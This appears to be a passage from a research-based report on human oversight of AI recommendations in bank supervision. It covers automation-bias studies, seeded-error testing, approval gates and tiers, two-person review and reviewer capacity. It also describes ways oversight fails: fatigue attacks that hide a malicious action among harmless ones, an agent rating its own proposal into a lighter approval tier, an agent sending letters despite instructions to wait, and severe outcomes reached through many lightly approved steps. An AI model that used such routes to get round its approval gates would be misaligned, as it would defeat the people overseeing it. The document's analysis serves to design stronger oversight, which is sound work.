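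Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. They also chose tasks that models find hard, and the raters were not experts. Even without AI help, the groups answered wrongly in nearly two thirds of the cases the model got wrong, so independent judgement does not guarantee a correct answer either.

### Selective deference

In three Dutch experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits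 had made the civil servants more alert.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

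The participants were equally reluctant to follow the fair and the generic AI. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The advice still changed how participants treated women. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women.

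A reviewer can resist a system's advice most of the time and still pass on its bias if, as in this study, the resistance does not depend on whether the advice is wrong. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Supervisors have a similar problem with feedback, because they may not learn for years whether an order was necessary.

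An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, by researchers who had run their own experiment, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor advice even over several rounds. It also gives a counterexample, in which child welfare experts in the UK corrected wrong algorithmic advice. These experts had professional knowledge and could draw on facts about the family that the algorithm lacked. A good supervisor has roughly the same advantages when reviewing advice about a bank.

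### Whether rationales help reviewers

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on performance on average across their experiments, even though a rationale gives reviewers something to check and could help them find errors. Explanations improved performance in some experiments and reduced it in others.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks, including law-school entrance questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations persuaded people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, rather than helping them test those answers.

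Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite in a 2023 study of 731 people solving mazes. In the hard mazes, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made them quick to check, but not when the explanation was itself laborious to follow. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a consistent finding that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

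Reviewers can check some claims about Bank A quickly. If a link opens the depositor list at the right rows and shows the calculation, a reviewer can check the 31% figure in seconds. No rationale makes it as easy to check a claim that the board never discussed something, and a fluent paragraph on the board's negligence may just make that claim more convincing.

The evidence from radiology is less clear than it first looks. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 higher than those who saw only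 a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and 25–31% of the time when it came alone. The model was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), and the advantage of showing reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following a wrong first entry 63–80% of the time.

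Models are also becoming very persuasive. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither test involved reviewers with a file to consult. But a system that can argue this well for a good cause can presumably do the same for a mistaken order, and a reviewer with twelve minutes would find it hard to resist. It would be prudent to show the reviewer the claims and their sources first, and the AI's written argument only on request.

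### Remedies that researchers have tested

If seeing the AI's answer first pulls people towards it, the obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people. They also tested two other "cognitive forcing" designs, one that made people wait and one that showed the AI's answer only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked them less, which matters for any tool whose use is voluntary.

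In the heart-sound trial that Neely describes, doctors who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they scored 52% and the other group scored 65%. With only 48 doctors, the gap may be due to chance, but it certainly doesn't support deciding first. Deciding first can help only if the first decision is reasonably good. In Bank A's case, deciding first would still give auditors a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the proposal to suspend the dividend.

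Showing reviewers alternative answers has worked poorly so far. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's leading answer was wrong but another of its three candidates was right. Of the raters who chose a listed answer, only 11% picked the right one on a test of spotting lies and 16% on one about values, even though the screen didn't show which answer the model preferred. Together with the results for ranked lists in radiology, this suggests that a list of options is a weak way to present contrary evidence. A document that contradicts a specific claim, such as the annex that records the board's discussion, might work better, but neither experiment tested that.

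*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) reports the most encouraging trial. In it, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on three other models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

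The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. A traffic light also works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more closely correlated (0.60) than those of people and models (0.41). If all four models read the same outdated limits for Bank A, the light will be green, and the reviewer may check even less than before.

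Forced checks are easy to design for supervision. The software could keep the approve button inactive until the reviewer has typed in the liquidity ratio from the original return, or named the meetings whose minutes they searched. Mitchell and colleagues propose several such measures, along with regular work without AI to maintain skills, rotation between tasks, and an end to volume targets that reward fast approval. These proposals draw on research in other fields, and nobody has yet shown that they help reviewers in supervision or similar work catch more wrong recommendations.

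### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Real decisions made with and without human involvement can rarely be compared, but Michigan's unemployment agency inadvertently made such a comparison possible. From October 2013, its MiDAS system searched benefit claims for discrepancies and could determine by itself that a person had committed fraud. The agency then demanded repayment and penalties of up to four times the amount.

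The state later reviewed the fraud determinations made up to August 2015, as Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The system had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Another 22,589 had some human involvement, and 44% of those were wrong. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of a smaller set of automated cases. Human involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, but nearly 10,000 of the determinations that involved a person were still wrongful accusations.

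The comparison can't support a firmer conclusion, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Suppose first that both groups began with the same mix, 85 false accusations in every 100. If staff let through all the genuine frauds, they must have stopped about 86% of the false accusations to bring the error rate down to 44%:

85 × (1 − 0.86) ≈ 12, and 12 ÷ (12 + 15) ≈ 44%

Suppose instead that the cases sent to staff were clearer from the start, and only 44 in every 100 were false accusations. The same final figure would then mean that staff stopped none of them. The published rates are therefore consistent with any detection rate from zero to 86%. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a click. MiDAS is strong evidence that error rates can be very high even with human involvement, but we can't infer much from it about how much the humans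 helped.

### Evidence from financial supervisors

There appears to be no published study of whether financial supervisors catch wrong AI recommendations. The closest is a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, which also supervises banks and insurers. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) gave 143 staff questions about either an insurer's published report or a large insurance dataset. Only some of the staff had a tool based on GPT-4o.

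On the report, staff with AI scored 17% higher for quality and took 33 minutes instead of 50. They did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when they had to gather it from several. On the dataset, staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% lower than the 36.5 scored by colleagues who had an ordinary spreadsheet instead, and they saved no significant amount of time.

The dataset questions had known answers, so staff with AI evidently submitted some wrong figures they could have avoided. But the trial didn't record how often the tool was wrong or how often staff corrected it, so it provides no detection rate. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which would probably make fewer mistakes on such data. *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) found large improvements in quality and efficiency when staff at the National Bank of Slovakia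 had access to generative AI. Neither result is strong evidence of how well a reviewer would catch a false claim in a finished recommendation.

Supervisors might do better than the doctors in these experiments did, since they can often consult colleagues, request documents and ask the bank about claims. They might also do worse, because a bank's file is much longer than a written medical case and the right answer is less certain. An authority can't settle this from studies of doctors, so it has to measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

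### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a recommendation known to be wrong that the authority places among real ones. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". Airports have long done something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes tests of whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them accurately, as an alternative to checklists of items such as whether there is a stop button.

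Seeding errors saves a great deal of work because the authority knows the right answers in advance. To find 50 natural errors in a system that is wrong 5% of the time, it would have to recheck about 1,000 recommendations, which would take 1,500 hours at 90 minutes each.

Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is 40%, but another 50 errors might have given a different result. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, the Wilson method, is

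(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught (0.4), n the number of seeded errors (50) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%. If 50 of the next 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, the authority can expect somewhere between 23 and 36 of them to pass. With 200 seeded errors and the same share caught, the interval would narrow to about 33–47%.

Fifty seeded errors are therefore enough to show that reviewers miss a lot, but not enough to rank the reviewers. If one team catches 20 of 50 and another catches 27, the true difference could be anything from about 5 percentage points in the first team's favour to 33 in the second's. If an authority gives each reviewer only five seeded errors a year, the differences between their scores will mostly be due to chance.

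A single detection rate can also hide how often reviewers miss the errors that matter most. The 20 catches might be 15 of 20 misquoted figures and 5 of 30 omissions, or detection rates of 75% and 17%. The low rate for omissions would matter because the order to Bank A rests partly on one. The authority should seed several kinds of error: a figure from the wrong column, an outdated limit, a document removed from the file, and a recommendation of "no action" on a firm that needed attention. It should also include some recommendations known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%.

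The result will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 real recommendations raises the share that are wrong from 5% to about 9.5%, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors, particularly if the same colleague writes them all. Spreading them thinly over a year and basing them on errors the system has made would reduce both problems.

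The software must stop a seeded recommendation from reaching a firm, even if the reviewer approves it. Staff should know that the authority uses seeds, but not which cases are seeded, and should learn the answer soon after deciding. This gives them the feedback that participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed should lead to a break, a rotation or more training for the reviewer. Using missed seeds in appraisals would encourage reviewers to hunt for seeds instead of reviewing cases.

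Some errors are hard to seed because experts disagree about the right answer. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found in *Noisy Experts?* that US bank examiners exercise significant personal discretion when they rate banks, even with no AI involved. An authority that seeds a false statement about Bank A's board can know for certain whether the reviewer caught it, but it can't be certain that a reviewer missed an error by approving a dividend suspension that one experienced supervisor considers excessive and another prudent.

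## Gates: which actions need stronger approval

An error that a reviewer misses in the order to Bank A could cost its shareholders their dividend and frighten its depositors, while one in a reminder about a late return would do little harm. Reviewers don't have time to examine everything closely, so most designs for AI agents reserve the most careful approval for certain actions. They do this with gates, which are points where software blocks an action until a person has given a stated form of approval.

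### Gates, warnings and later checks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three groups. The agent carries out low-risk actions, such as a web search, without asking. It notifies the user after a medium-risk action, such as saving an email as a draft, and continues. It stops before a high-risk or irreversible action, and the user has to approve, reject or change the action. Only this third group has a gate, because a notification has no effect if nobody reads it.

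Some agents also show their results to a person after acting, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents. This later review works well for a draft report on the authority's own server, but is too late for a letter that Bank A's treasurer has already read.

A gate has to block the action itself. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends setting fixed limits in the software rather than relying on instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. If a supervisor's AI agent has a working email account and is only instructed to wait for approval, it can still send a letter without approval. The mail server should reject any letter to a firm unless the letter has a valid approval number.

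An approval step can also let the reviewer change the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, plain confirmation and "return of control", in which a person changes the details or adds context before the action goes ahead. The reviewer who moved Bank A's deadline from 30 days to 60 needed return of control.

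The authority then has to make sure it sends exactly what the person approved. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software for financial agents that ties each approval to one exact text or order and rechecks the approval if the facts change. The software also prevents one kind of approval from being used as another. For example, setting money aside for an order does not give a trading system permission to place the order. For Bank A, approval of a draft letter would not count as approval to send it, and any approval would lapse if the bank resubmitted its liquidity return. The prototype followed its rules in 616 test cases written for the purpose, but this does not show that the rules catch enough errors.

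### Criteria for choosing the level of approval

Designers mostly use four criteria: severity, reversibility, confidence and the effect on third parties.

Severity is the harm that an action would do if it were wrong. Reversibility is hard to apply to supervision. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, and by that standard every supervisory measure is irreversible, since Bank A can infer from even a question what worries its supervisor. An authority needs a finer scale, based on how quickly it could undo the effects and what damage would remain. Confidence is the system's estimated probability that its output is right. Third parties include Bank A's shareholders and depositors, who take no part in the exchange between the bank and the authority but may suffer much of the harm.

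*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gates actions by their reversibility and impact. The software applies its rules in a fixed order: it blocks forbidden actions, then allows listed safe ones, then sends everything else to a person. This order is sensible because an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person.

Even with clear criteria, people may disagree about particular actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each sorted the same 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing software or deleting files. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and Turan chose hard cases. Still,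 an authority would probably do better to list its measures by name and assign each an approval level in advance than to rely on each reviewer's sense of how severe a case is.

### Two schemes from 2026

The design by Fatouros and colleagues for financial cybersecurity teams has three tiers of approval. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) also uses three tiers, for AI agents that write software at banks and other regulated firms. The two schemes number their tiers in opposite directions, so the table lists them from lightest to strictest.

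| | Cybersecurity (Fatouros and colleagues) | Software (Kang) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | Tier 1: lookups, summaries, sorting of alerts. No approval | Tier 3: internal tools. Automatic tests and monitoring |
| Middle | Tier 2: medium-impact or reversible steps, draft notices to a regulator. An analyst countersigns | Tier 2: code that affects customers directly, or indirectly if it involves personal data or can't be undone. A person approves the release |
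| Strictest | Tier 3: severe, hard to reverse, customer-affecting or legally binding steps. A named person approves and records a justification | Tier 1: functions for which regulators expect human involvement, such as credit approval. A person approves the plan, and later the release, with reasons |
| What sets the tier | The main AI agent | Fixed rules and a register of functions |

The strictest tiers differ most in when a person gets involved. In the cybersecurity design, the person sees a finished proposal. Kang's scheme also requires approval before the agent writes any code, when it is still easy to change direction. Similarly, a supervisor could approve the question before the system investigates it. That would have been a chance to reword the request for "a closer look" at Bank A's large depositors.

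The boundaries between the tiers in the table are not always clear. Fatouros and colleagues describe an email that seems to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The system rates the case as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71, which places it in the middle tier. It recommends holding the payment and marks the hold as reversible. But if the client did write the email, the hold could make them miss a deadline, and actions that affect customers belong in the strictest tier.

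Kang's rules are in the wrong order. When a task's classification is uncertain, the software should assign the task to the strictest tier. However, the published algorithm checks for uncertainty only after it has sent all remaining tasks that directly affect customers to the middle tier. An uncertain internal task therefore gets more scrutiny than an equally uncertain one that directly affects customers, which contradicts Kang's proof that higher risk never leads to less oversight. Checking for uncertainty before applying any rule that assigns a lighter tier would fix this.

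Kang would let tasks move to a lighter approval tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if there were no anomalies, people had rejected fewer than 5% and compliance staff agreed. Twenty clean releases are weak evidence, because even if 14% of releases were faulty and every fault came to light, 20 in a row would be clean about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The low rejection rate is also ambiguous. IMDA lists it as a possible sign that people approve without looking, which would be a reason for more oversight. Neither scheme has results from real use, and Kang's estimate that tiered approval would preserve 84–97% of the agents' speed is based on assumed figures.

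### A scheme for supervisory measures

Supervisors used tiers for their decisions long before they had AI agents. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2024), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sorts most decisions that require a formal notice into three types. It expects Type A decisions to have a significant impact on the firm's ability to do business or on the regulator's own objectives, Type B a moderate impact and Type C a low one. The more important the firm and the greater the impact, the more senior the committee that decides. A Type C decision moves up to Type B if it may set a sensitive precedent. Neither AI scheme has a criterion for precedent, though an authority that follows an AI recommendation for one bank may find it hard to treat the next bank differently.

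The euro area also sends harder cases upwards. Under a European Central Bank (2019) decision on powers that come from national law, managers can decide cases that meet set criteria. Cases that don't, or that a manager finds too complex, go to the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council. The ECB has a similar rule for licence withdrawals. When a case goes to these two bodies, the Supervisory Board proposes a complete draft, which takes effect unless the Governing Council objects within at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Governing Council is therefore on the loop for the ECB's most severe measures, meaning that it can block them but does not have to approve them.

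The following scheme is only an illustration, and no authority uses it. It combines these ideas with the evidence that an AI recommendation needs.

| Tier | Measure | Who approves | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reminder, question or information request | One supervisor on the firm's team | The exact text, the reason for it, and a count of recent requests to the firm |
| 2 | Finding or rating | A reviewer who did not request the recommendation | An opened source for each claim, the contrary evidence and a list of missing documents |
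| 3 | Binding requirement that the authority can lift without lasting harm, such as extra liquid assets | A reviewer and a head of division | The same, plus recomputed figures, the legal basis, milder alternatives and the firm's reply |
| 4 | Restriction on shareholders, business or named people, such as a dividend suspension, a large fine or the removal of a director | A committee of three, including someone with no earlier part in the case | The same, plus a second check from the original documents and reasons in the committee's own words |
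| 5 | Licence withdrawal | The authority's highest board | The same, plus a file that staff have put together without the AI system and a plan for customers |

Suspending Bank A's dividend belongs in tier 4, and requiring it to hold extra liquid assets belongs in tier 3. When a recommendation combines actions from different tiers, the software should send all of it to the highest of those tiers, though a reviewer could split it and let the liquidity requirement go ahead alone.

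The suspension can't be fully reversed. The authority can lift it after six months and the bank can then pay, but nobody can compensate the shareholders who sold at a lower price in the meantime, or bring back a depositor who saw the news and left. At tier 4, somebody would have to check the claim about the board against the original papers and the bank would have replied, so the missing annex would probably be found. The law already reserves most orders of this kind for senior people and gives the bank a hearing, so the gate mainly adds the requirement that somebody check the evidence without relying on the system.

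### Two-person approval

A common way to strengthen a gate is to require two people to approve an action, as Article 14(5) of the AI Act does for remote biometric identification. Under the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the user may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

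The rule doesn't apply to financial supervision, but UK law has a similar rule for formal notices. At least two people must normally make the decision, including one from outside the investigation. This protects against an investigator who has become attached to a case, but less well against a misleading file, because the outsider knows only what the file contains.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 40% of wrong recommendations, and a refusal by either one blocks the measure. One reviewer alone lets 60% of errors pass. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they always miss the same errors, 60% still pass and the second reviewer has added nothing but a signature. In general, the share that passes is

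(1 − *D*)² + *ρ* × *D*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is the detection rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, for instance, 48% pass.

Two reviewers who read the same rationale are more likely to make the same mistake. If both reviewers of Bank A's case read that the board never discussed its depositors and look through the same six documents, both will find no record of a discussion and approve. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already signed may also look less closely.

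Two reviewers can catch more errors by dividing the work than by checking independently. If one concentrates on figures and rules and the other on missing documents, and each catches 40% of errors with no overlap, only 20% pass (100% − 40% − 40%). The second reviewer should therefore start from the original documents, without seeing the rationale or the first reviewer's verdict, and answer a different question. Two reviewers also block more good recommendations than one. If each wrongly refuses 5%, two working independently refuse 9.75%.

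Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of human reviewers and an automated check on the same cases. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and at one point replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

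The people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16. People alone let through 86% of dangerous commands, and the software alone let through 11%. Using both reduced this to about 10%, only slightly better than the software alone.

The result suggests that an independent automated check could be a better second reviewer than a second tired person, at least for errors that software can recognise. But Anthropic was making the case for its own product, the testers had nothing of their own at stake, and approving a command is much quicker than reviewing a bank's file. An automated check that relied on the same outdated limits as the system would still miss the error in Bank A's third claim.

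### How many cases reviewers can check

Gates also have to fit the time reviewers have. Suppose an authority's system produces 400 recommendations a week and its reviewers have 90 hours to check them, an average of 13.5 minutes each. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can properly check only 120, with no time left for the other 280.

Gating the 40 most severe recommendations takes 30 hours and leaves 60 hours for the remaining 360, or 10 minutes each. In general, if *n* cases get the full 45 minutes and the rest get *m* minutes, the hours suffice as long as

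45*n* + *m*(400 − *n*) ≤ 5,400

Reviewers can fully check at most 40 cases if they spend 10 minutes on each of the others, or 85 if they spend 5. If two people each spend 45 minutes on each of the 40 severe cases, those cases take 60 hours, which leaves 5 minutes for each of the others. An authority that adds a second signature without adding staff therefore takes the time from cases outside the gate. These estimates are optimistic, because Tier 4 and 5 cases would need far more than 45 minutes in practice.

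The gate will also miss some severe cases. If the software sends 5% of the 40 weekly cases to the lighter queue by mistake, it misroutes two a week, or about 100 a year. Most of those recommendations may be right. If 5% are wrong, about five wrong severe recommendations a year would get only a ten-minute review. Meanwhile, nearly 2,000 severe cases a year would go through the gate. If 5% of those are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, about 59 errors would pass. Improving the check at the gate would then prevent more harm than perfecting the routing. Routing matters more if the software misroutes cases because it has misunderstood them, since its recommendations in those cases are more likely to be wrong. If half the misrouted recommendations were wrong, misrouting would add about 50 errors a year.

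Requiring approval for every action can let more dangerous actions through than requiring it for only some. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25, then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of all actions. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue, so it isn't evidence of how fast real people tire. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence that people do tire. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since they missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, fewer requests alone would not have made them good reviewers.

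*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear out reviewers. Turan's simulation hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The malicious action was approved 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%. A bank with something to hide could try this by filing dozens of trivial corrections in the same week as an important one.

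### A recommendation to do nothing

Both published schemes assign tiers to actions, so a recommendation to take no action would probably get the lightest tier. The Prudential Regulation Authority's committees have the same gap. Their procedure starts when staff recommend a notice, so no committee considers the case if staff wrongly decide that a bank needs no attention.

The first run of Bank A's case recommended no action. If that recommendation had been wrong and the bank had failed three months later, depositors and other banks would have suffered far more than shareholders do from a suspended dividend. An authority can reduce this risk by basing the approval tier on how much harm a wrong recommendation would cause, whatever it proposes. For example, closing a case without action could require a second reviewer whenever a bank's liquidity ratio has fallen by more than ten points in two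 quarters. The trigger has to be a figure that ordinary software can check, because a system that has missed a problem will not report it as severe. Reviewers can't examine every firm for which the system recommends no action, so the authority would have to check a sample of those that don't meet the trigger.

### Small steps that add up

An agent could also reach a severe result through steps that each need only light approval. Suppose it sends Bank A four questions about its depositors, then two findings, then a letter inviting the board to consider postponing the dividend. The board, having received seven letters in two months, postpones it. A tier 4 order would have had the same result, but here no committee has met and the bank has no decision to appeal.

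A running total can catch some of this. If a question counts as 1, a finding as 3 and a binding requirement as 10, the four questions and two findings add up to 10. A rule that sends everything to a senior reviewer once a firm reaches 10 points in six months would have stopped the last letter. The weights are arbitrary, but the rule at least ensures that somebody looks at the whole sequence. IMDA's framework describes a similar limit at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, where the head of human resources caps the total a payroll agent can transfer, setting the cap before each monthly run.

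The authority should also choose the approval tier by what a letter is meant to achieve, not by its legal form. An invitation to postpone a dividend then needs the same approval as an order to postpone it.

Reviewing the agent's plan at the start may also help. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people are much more willing to disagree with a plan, but not that they catch more dangers that way, since they may reject plans mostly because they prefer a different approach.

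### A system that rates its own proposal

In the cybersecurity design, the main agent decides which approval tier its proposal needs, so an error in the proposal can also affect the choice of tier. If the system describes the dividend suspension as a "temporary and reversible step to conserve capital", the wording that misleads the reviewer also lowers the level of approval required.

Fatouros and colleagues plan to test the routing and would accept a macro-F1 of 0.9, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three tiers. Suppose a test has 200 cases for the lightest tier, 160 for the middle tier and 40 severe cases for the strictest. If the agent sends 16 of the severe cases to the middle tier and routes everything else correctly, the F1 scores are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.75, which average 0.90. The agent passes even though it sent 40% of the severe cases to a weaker gate than they required.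 An authority should set a separate limit on the share of severe cases sent to a lower tier.

Fixed rules like Kang's avoid the problem of self-rating, but Kang acknowledges that wrong information entered with confidence can still put a task in the wrong tier. For supervisory measures, ordinary software can read the type of measure from a required field and look up its tier in a list. The model could request a higher tier but never a lower one, and a measure missing from the list would stay blocked. People who rate the measures they recommend may also be tempted to choose too low a tier. At the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff recommend notices and also determine the category of each proposed decision.

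### Unreliable confidence scores

Some software lets an agent ask for help only when its confidence falls below a threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Microsoft's Agent Framework as an example. This works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that recommendations given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose the system gives 300 of its 400 weekly recommendations a confidence above the threshold, averaging 95% across those 300. The authority would expect 15 of them to be wrong. If only 85% are right, 45 are wrong, and none of those gets the full check. The authority can discover this by comparing stated confidence with the results of careful checks, including some on recommendations above the threshold, because checking only the doubtful ones would not show how often the confident ones are wrong.

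A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not cover what the supervisor needs to know. For example, the system may be 97% sure that the minutes on file contain no discussion of the large depositors, and be right, even though the board discussed them in an annex that nobody filed. Confidence in the facts also doesn't make a dividend suspension proportionate. Low confidence is a good reason to move a recommendation up a tier, but a severe measure should keep its tier however confident the system is.

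### Bank runs

During a bank run, waiting for approval can itself cause harm. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the authorities closed it the next day. Bank A has €5.45 billion of liquid assets, while its ten largest depositors hold €7.44 billion. Even with four of them locked in by contract, the other six could seriously damage the bank by withdrawing their money over a weekend.

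IMDA suggests that software should refuse an action by default if the people who must approve it are unreachable. This is right for most supervisory measures. During a bank run, however, blocking a request to the bank for hourly figures leaves the authority without current information, and delaying a restriction on withdrawals lets the fastest depositors take out their money, leaving less for the rest.

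Removing the gate would be worse, because a false alarm could start a run. If the system mistakes a late payment for the beginning of a run and orders Bank A to stop paying its depositors, the order would confirm depositors' fears about the bank.

Existing procedures speed up approval in urgent cases but still require people to give it. At the Prudential Regulation Authority, two decision-makers can act in an urgent case, one of them from outside the investigation, and a supervisory notice can take effect immediately. An authority that uses AI could add a weekend on-call rota of approvers who know the banks concerned. It could also let emergency measures expire after 48 hours unless a full committee renews them, because decisions made within an hour get less scrutiny.

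The default for an unanswered approval request should depend on the measure, and people should choose it before any crisis. If nobody responds within 30 minutes, the system might send Bank A a prepared request for hourly liquidity figures, which is confidential and puts little burden on the bank. It should never restrict withdrawals or publish anything without a person's approval, however long the request goes unanswered. The authority should also test the rota on an ordinary Sunday, because if no reviewer is available, the system will apply the default without anyone judging the case.

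## Approving each case or overseeing the system

Approval gates require the most careful review for the most damaging measures. Reviewers still approve hundreds of lesser recommendations a week, spending a few minutes on each. Some critics would replace these quick approvals with system-level oversight, in which staff test the AI system, sample its output and monitor its overall results.

### The argument against approving every case

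The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system produces more recommendations than reviewers can properly check.
2. Reviewers miss many wrong recommendations even when they do check.
3. Their approval leads other people to believe that the recommendations are safe.
4. The same hours would prevent more harm if staff spent them on testing, sampling and monitoring.
5. Therefore the authority should stop approving each case.

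The first premise is often true, as with the reviewers who had time to check 120 recommendations properly but received 400. But the authority chose that volume. It could set the system to make fewer recommendations or hire more reviewers, so a shortage of time isn't by itself a reason to stop approving each case.

The second premise has good support from medicine and software, but none yet from financial supervision.

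The third premise comes largely from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies on algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green found that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. The policies also make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who decides. For example, because "a supervisor always has the last word", a board might accept a tool that ranks one firm in ten wrongly. Without that assurance, the board would have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable.

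Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency must justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives then review the justification and can reject the proposal. A bank supervisor would have to test before launch whether its reviewers catch errors planted on purpose, then defend the results before a body such as a parliamentary committee. It could do this without publishing the thresholds that banks might exploit.

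This supports the third premise but not the conclusion. Under Green's proposal, an agency that can't show that its reviewers catch errors may have to give up the algorithm. People who cite the critique as a reason to remove the reviewers and keep the algorithm leave this out.

### What sampling and monitoring can find

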